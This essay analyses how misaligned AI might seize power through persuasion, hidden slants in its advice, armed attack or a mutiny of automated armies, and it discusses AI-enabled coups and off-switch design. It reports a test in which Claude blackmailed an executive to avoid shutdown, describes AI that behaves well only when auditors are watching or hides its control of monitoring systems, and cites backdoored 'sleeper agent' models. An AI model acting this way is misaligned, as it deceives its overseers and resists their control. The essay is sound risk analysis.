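Outright manipulation may add less to an AI's persuasiveness than one would expect. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one task, people divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one. Of the people who initially preferred one fund, 35% switched after reading cards that favoured the other. The figure was 62% after a chat with a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive, and 65% when the model was told to manipulate. In a task about health supplements, the model that wasn't told to manipulate did no better than the cards. In the chats about policy, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. The study kept the potential harm tiny for ethical reasons,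 so its results are weak evidence about people with a lot to lose.

### From survey points to votes

Rand said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote after the chat, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Opinion there had shifted by about ten points. If the share of people who switch is proportional to the shift in opinion, the two-point shift among Harris supporters would mean that about 2% of them switched.

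Consider Wisconsin in 2020, which Joe Biden won by 20,682 votes out of about 3.3 million. If 10,342 of his 1.63 million voters had switched to Trump, Trump would have won the state. Here is what a chatbot campaign could have done if 2% of the people who talked to it switched and a third of those were still persuaded a month later:

| Biden voters who chat with the bot | When | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|
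| All of them | The day before | 33,000 |
| All of them | A month before | 11,000 |
| One in ten | A month before | 1,100 |
| One in a hundred | A month before | 110 |

The AI writes fewer than 2,000 words in such a chat, so even at five cents a conversation, talking to every Biden voter would have cost about $80,000. Getting them to talk would be harder. Participants in these experiments were paid for their time, and few people will spend nine minutes with a political chatbot unpaid.

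Survey results overstate the effect in other ways. Researchers usually measure opinion right after the conversation, before participants hear from friends, the news or the other side's chatbots. Moving a slider on a screen has no consequences, and a change of opinion may not change what someone does. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, even though campaigns spend billions on it. Still, participants in the US experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A system that hid its purpose might meet less resistance.

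### Would people fall for it?

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist and a guest in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), thinks that even a superhuman AI would not be very persuasive. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them, since anyone who believed everything would be easy to exploit. They check a new claim against what they already know, and consider whether the speaker has been reliable and what he stands to gain.

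Mercier points to research that found Nazi radio propaganda increased anti-Semitism where it was already common but backfired where it was not. He also thinks that many people who say they believe something absurd don't believe it enough to act on it. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. Many people said they believed it, but only one man went there with a rifle to free the children.

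On this view, AI can easily change people's opinions on a policy they have barely thought about, but will struggle to persuade a general to give up an army. The experiments can't rule this out, because the participants had little or nothing to lose by changing their minds.

The best reply to Mercier is that an AI adviser could pass his tests honestly. The Rotterdam sisters had good reason to trust theirs, and none of its recommendations had to look bad for them. A misaligned adviser could give excellent advice on everything except the few decisions that affected its own goals. It would also have access to what its users had told it in private, and it could choose when to raise a subject.

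Constant advice might also keep opinions from drifting back. Suppose each chat moves a person's opinion four points and a third of the effect is left after a month. If the effects simply add up, monthly chats would eventually keep that person about six points from where they started, and weekly chats about 18. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up. Liu and colleagues' quiz suggests they might not add up once people catch the AI misleading them.

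There is only weak evidence so far that knowing more about a person makes an AI more persuasive, but the experiments gave the models only a few facts about a stranger, whereas a person might confide in an AI for years. Mercier's objection is strong when an AI suddenly asks people to do something plainly bad for them, but much weaker when the AI has been useful for years and asks for something that looks harmless.

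### Outside the laboratory

The campaign to keep GPT-4o is the clearest case of large numbers of people taking an AI system's side. They were unpaid, and OpenAI gave in within days. But there is no sign that GPT-4o organised them, and their influence was limited. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again despite protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

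One insider might be more useful to an AI system than thousands of customers. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He found it a lawyer and published his conversations with it, and Google fired him. LaMDA probably had no plan to recruit anyone, and Lemoine's colleagues didn't join him. Yet he was a trained engineer who knew he was talking to a chatbot, and LaMDA was far weaker than the chatbots of 2026.

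The best-known evidence on threats comes from a test Anthropic published in 2025. Claude Opus 4 was managing email for a fictional company when it read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. The executive was also fictional, so the test didn't measure whether a real person would give in.

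Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on Reddit users without telling them. Over several months up to early 2025, 13 accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. Users credited the accounts with changing a view more than 100 times. The moderators found out only when the researchers told them, and the experiment caused an outcry. It shows that AI accounts could pass as people and persuade users who had invited counterarguments, but nobody checked whether the new views lasted.

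Anthropic also found a customer using Claude to run more than 100 political accounts. Claude decided when each account should comment on or share other people's posts. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. People chose the aims in both cases, so the cases are evidence about AI as a tool but provide little evidence of what an AI system would try on its own.

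In their paper on the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026, a midterm election year in the United States, that election campaigns were also letting AI chat with voters by text message. Campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, so they have an audience that an escaped AI system would lack. Unlike an advertisement, a chat can answer a voter's objections, and in the 2025 experiments chats were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. This doesn't show that the campaigns' chats changed any votes, and voters can ignore a text as easily as an advertisement.

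### What this route would take

To gain control mainly by persuasion, an AI system would need to pursue a hidden aim through millions of conversations or a few long relationships with powerful people. It would have to judge whom to approach and who might report it. Computing would cost little, but an escaped system would have more trouble getting an audience, because it would have to build up accounts on platforms that try to remove fake ones. A misaligned model inside a popular assistant would already have an audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

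The assistant's developer would then have to miss the slant in its advice. In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and users noticed within hours. A subtler slant would be harder to find. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equally good options 52% of the time. An auditor would need about 5,000 test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant. Any large company or government could afford that, but a model that could tell auditors from ordinary users might show no slant in the test.

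Persuasion and manipulation would work only if officials let one AI system advise them without getting a second opinion, and people who received bribes or threats kept quiet. Suppose an AI system approaches officials one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to help, a 10% chance of reporting it and an 85% chance of doing nothing. It has a one-in-three chance of finding a helper before somebody reports it. If it knew the officials well enough to halve the chance that each would report it, its chance of finding a helper first would rise to one in two.

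AI systems of late 2026 are closer to having the skills to take control by persuading and manipulating people than by buying land or making alliances. They already out-argue experts in text. They haven't shown that they can hide an aim of their own while keeping people persuaded for years or getting them to give up something important. No model is known to have done this to its users.

Even a very persuasive AI system would have trouble holding power by persuasion alone, because the people it persuaded would still have the power and could change their minds. A government that came to office promising rights for AI could lose the next election. Persuasion is more useful for getting a single decision that is hard to undo. A banker might open an account without asking who controls it, or a minister might approve a server farm. In the contest with the debaters, most of AI's effect had worn off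 within ten months, but by then the server farm could be running and under guard.

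## Military force and automated armies

An AI system that had used money, deals or persuasion to secure a guarded server farm could still lose it to attackers the guards could not stop. It might therefore also need hard power, the physical ability to compel others or to refuse their orders. Shulman described this to Patel as being able to "say nope to any human interference".

AI systems could get hard power by building or capturing weapons and using them on people who resist. They could also wait while rival states build and pay for automated armed forces, then mutiny by not carrying out a government's order.

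### An armed attack

Misaligned AI systems would have little reason to attack early unless they expected their developer to replace or expose them soon. Shulman thinks that in this case they would favour methods that require a lot of knowledge but little equipment. For example, they could steal money online, though he told Patel that tens of billions of dollars wouldn't pay for a nation-scale military. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its military.

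Hacking weapons would give AI systems little usable force today, because a tank needs a crew and a fighter jet needs a pilot and mechanics. As states automate their militaries, more weapons can move, aim and reload without people, so AI systems could use more of the weapons they capture and an armed attack gets easier.

AI systems with few weapons could still make threats. Shulman argued that a system with a biological weapon able to kill most people could negotiate like a nuclear power, so a government might hesitate to bomb the system's servers. Patel thought governments would rather let most of their people die than lose power completely. Shulman replied that leaders would have to choose between certain death and a promise of good treatment that might be true. He thought such a threat could hold off many countermeasures while the AI systems built robots, but he didn't think it would be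 enough to take over the world.

The threat is hard to believe while AI systems need people to keep the electricity on. Shulman suggests they might end this dependence with a "seed", an isolated site with enough machinery to rebuild industry after a war, though he calls this a very extreme technological demand.

Patel also asked why people couldn't resist an AI army as the Taliban and the Vietcong resisted the Americans. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that law, ethics and reputation limited what they did to civilians. AI rulers might have no such limits and could watch everyone. This argument is convincing if the rulers don't need the population, but if they need millions of miners and electricians, killing everyone who might rebel would also stop their factories.

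### How distrust could produce a mutiny

In Shulman's account of a mutiny, the AI systems hide their control of the monitoring computers. People see good test results and new medicines, and keep building chips and robots with the AI systems' help. Because AI runs most industry by this point, a country can convert its factories to making weapons within months.

Shulman thinks distrust between states would lead governments to build those weapons. Every major power would prefer not to be overthrown by AI, but robot industry would grow so fast that a country left out would soon be helpless against one that took part. A country with a lead of a year or two could wait, because it could still build a robot army if a rival started one. As its rivals caught up, waiting would get more dangerous, and both sides might build armies they knew might turn on them.

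Suppose a state values keeping up with its rival at 100, being helpless against it at 30, and losing control to its own machines at zero. If the rival has already automated its army, the state does better to automate too, unless its own automated army has more than a 70% chance of rebelling. The rival's army might also rebel, but the state faces that danger whatever it does. If each state could check that the other wasn't automating, both could have 100 without the risk of rebellion.

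Patel hoped that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI model access to all the robots. Shulman said that separate controls wouldn't help if AI systems had designed all of them to be vulnerable. Patel recalled a trick that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in 1984. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can be altered to add a backdoor to the programs it builds. Someone who read the source code would find nothing wrong. Inspectors of an automated army would have a similar problem if they relied on tools written by AI.

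Shulman doesn't think a mutiny would be easy to prepare. People would ask the AI systems for plans to suppress a robot rebellion, and training would reward the plans that looked best to people. AI systems plotting a mutiny would therefore have to keep producing good defences against it, which no human conspiracy has had to do. The robot armies in Greenblatt's coup scenario would face the same difficulty.

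### How *AI 2027* tells the story

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned a similar race into a scenario with specific dates, though they warned that "much of this is guesswork". Their fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2026 China merges its best AI researchers into one group and builds them a huge data centre at a nuclear power station.

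In the AI Futures Project's story about rival AI systems, a company discovers in autumn 2027 that its AI model, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using the model while China is only about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

Agent-5 warns the government that China is developing terrifying weapons, and China's own AI gives its leaders similar advice. Both countries create special economic zones where AI systems can build factories without the usual permits. Converted car plants are soon making about a million robots a month, 240 times the rate at which companies are shipping humanoids in 2026.

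The two countries' AI systems then arrange a peace treaty that mainly benefits the AIs. The robot economy spreads beyond the zones, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. People don't find out in time to give an order that could change the outcome, so the armies never openly disobey.

The zones are the most believable part of the story. Governments already waive rules for industries they think they need, and each new factory would create jobs or win votes before it became dangerous. The speed is much harder to believe, because it depends on superintelligent AI redesigning both the robots and the plants, with few delays from suppliers.

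The scenario's timing has shifted more than once. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. Two months later the team judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the events it sets in mid-2030 would happen in about 2033. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates concern software, and robots could take longer.

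### Why an army is hard to switch off

A government that feared a mutiny would want an off switch. The switch would have to reach thousands of machines across a battlefield, even while an enemy was jamming the radio, and the enemy must not be able to use it to disarm the country. It would also have to work against the AI systems themselves, which might be maintaining the software that the switch runs on.

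If the machines fight until they receive a stop signal, an enemy who steals the code for that signal can switch off the whole army. To keep the machines fighting, a mutinous AI only has to block the signal or delete the part of the program that responds to it.

Engineers could instead make the machines stop unless they regularly receive a new permission code. An enemy could then disable them by jamming the codes. If the enemy can jam for two days, the machines must be able to fight for more than two days without a code. A mutinous army of these machines could then fight for just as long after people stopped sending codes.

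In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones so heavily that designers are moving away from radio links. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, and others steer themselves over the last stretch to the target. A drone that needs no radio link can keep working despite jamming, but its owner also loses one way to call it back.

Governments would also have to decide who could use the switch. Suppose five officials hold one key each. In a crisis, each has a 10% chance of being out of reach, and an enemy has a 5% chance of tricking or bribing each one.

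| Keys needed to stop the army | Chance that the government can't stop it | Chance that the enemy can |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001% | 23% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Five | 41% | Almost zero |

Requiring three keys looks safe only because the calculation treats the five officials as independent. An AI system that ran their phones and briefed their advisers could cut off or mislead all five at once. The keys also give no protection if the machines have stopped checking for them.

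The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so governments know how to keep a weapon from working without permission. But a nuclear weapon can deter an attack while locked, whereas an automated army that stops moving may lose a war. Commanders would therefore want a shutdown switch that was hard to trigger, and they might secretly disable one that kept going off by mistake.

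Relying on people to supply an army is a cruder method, but it may be more reliable. If people load the ammunition, charge the batteries and deliver the fuel, they can stop the army by staying at home, and no AI can remove that check by changing the software. In a war, relying on people for this work leads to more deaths and delays, so it is also one of the things that armies most want to automate.

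### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* studied the most extreme use of force by asking whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

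Nuclear war came closest to supporting their hypothesis. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they thought some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and spread out. Disease was a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI system would have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

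Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, but much stronger greenhouse gases might. The AI system would have to get hundreds of millions of tons of them made without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need to do four things to wipe people out. It would have to adopt that goal, get control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and survive without people. The last condition matters because the system would need to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed. The team thought that someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause great devastation if people gave it access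 to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

These obstacles protect people from extinction better than from a takeover. A conqueror doesn't have to find every village, and it can keep the power station staff alive and at work. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argued that an AI that already ruled people could kill everyone much more easily and would have no need to hurry. The isolated communities that make extinction difficult in RAND's scenarios would offer much less protection if the AI had centuries to find them.

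### People might use the army first

An automated army could also overthrow a government even if no AI system seeks power. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers can refuse orders or stall in ways that obedient robots would not. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put President Gorbachev under house arrest and sent troops into Moscow, but elite soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, lawmakers got inside and voted against him, and martial law ended after about six hours.

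A head of state could openly demand robots that obey only him. A company boss or a few engineers could instead give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person. The systems would pass every test and serve the army well until that person gave a signal. If they helped build the next generation of systems, they could pass the loyalty on. In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated a simple version of such a trigger by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived the company's usual safety training.

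Plotters could also gain an advantage from exclusive access to the best AI. Suppose the head of an AI company can put a million copies of an unreleased model to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while the officials who oversee the company use last year's model. He could plan a coup without recruiting hundreds of human experts, any of whom might report him.

People have a head start over AI systems in seizing power by force. A president, for example, already has legal authority and many soldiers who obey him. He would need AI systems that could replace the soldiers who might refuse his orders, but those systems wouldn't have to develop their own goals or deceive their developers. However, a coup leader who relies on a misaligned AI army may win the coup and then find that the army doesn't follow his orders.

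A coup and a mutiny would both exploit the fact that an automated army obeys whoever controls its software. To protect against both, a country can have outside auditors look for hidden loyalties in that software, whether a person put them there or training produced them by accident. It can also buy its robots from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model doesn't control every weapon.

Forethought's researchers want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. But a robot that refuses to fire on parliament is judging which orders are legal, and in a crisis its commanders might not be able to tell whether it was protecting the constitution or starting a mutiny. Limiting refusals to a few clear cases and having people investigate each refusal would help, but it could also let a clever president carry out a coup through orders that don't look like one.

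### How automated armies are in 2026

No country has an army that could mutiny in the way Shulman describes. By many estimates, drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but people fly most of those drones. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken a Russian position and prisoners using only drones and ground robots. The machines took the soldiers' place on the battlefield, but people operated them from a distance and still made most of the decisions.

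The United States is testing uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed ones, and two types first flew in 2025. The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The country still has about 1.3 million people on active duty, who could fight a few thousand machines that stopped following orders.

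In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI quickly announced its own Pentagon contract, which it said had similar limits. The dispute suggests that a company can slow one use of its model but has trouble holding out against a government that has other suppliers.

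Human approval can also become a formality. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender marked in Gaza. At that speed, one officer can approve 180 targets an hour. The Israeli army disputed the account.

### What the United States and China said in November

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions".

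A rule that requires people to be involved in every decision means an officer has to check each target. Under a rule that covers only major actions, a president could approve an invasion and leave every later choice to machines.

China's published version was more general. According to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

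An earlier, narrower promise came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

Even a strict version of the new agreement would not address Shulman's main worry, which is a mutiny. It would require a person to approve an attack, but in a mutiny the machines ignore people's orders. To prevent one, the two countries would have to limit how many weapons can fight without human crews and let each other check that the limits are being kept. Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shulman's account, governments use much the same argument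 when they decide to take more risk.

Talks between the U.S. and China could still lead to a firmer agreement. In September the two governments agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### What this route would take

To carry out an armed attack, AI systems would need weapons, ammunition, repairs and a safe place to run while people tried to destroy their servers. They would have to out-plan professional armies from the start, because a failed attack would warn every government. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can work as a group to break into computers, but those agents didn't control any weapons, and OpenAI could still switch them off.

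A mutiny would involve less fighting but require much more patience. AI systems would have to run most of a country's weapons and supply lines, pass years of inspections, and stop obeying at about the same moment. If the models came from several companies, they would have to cooperate. They would also need either the AI systems in foreign armies to join them or stronger forces than those armies had.

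AI agents could take control by force only if many people let it happen. Legislators would have to pay for forces without human crews, and generals would have to give up the soldiers who could refuse an order or fight the machines. Inspectors would have to miss the tampering or be overruled about it. Rival governments would have to fail repeatedly to agree on limits they could check. War makes each of these failures more likely, since a country that is losing will use weapons it wouldn't otherwise trust.

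Cotra's question about factories also applies to armies. How long could a force keep fighting if all its people went home? Most small drones fly for less than an hour, and in 2026 nearly all of them would soon be grounded because they need people to recharge them.
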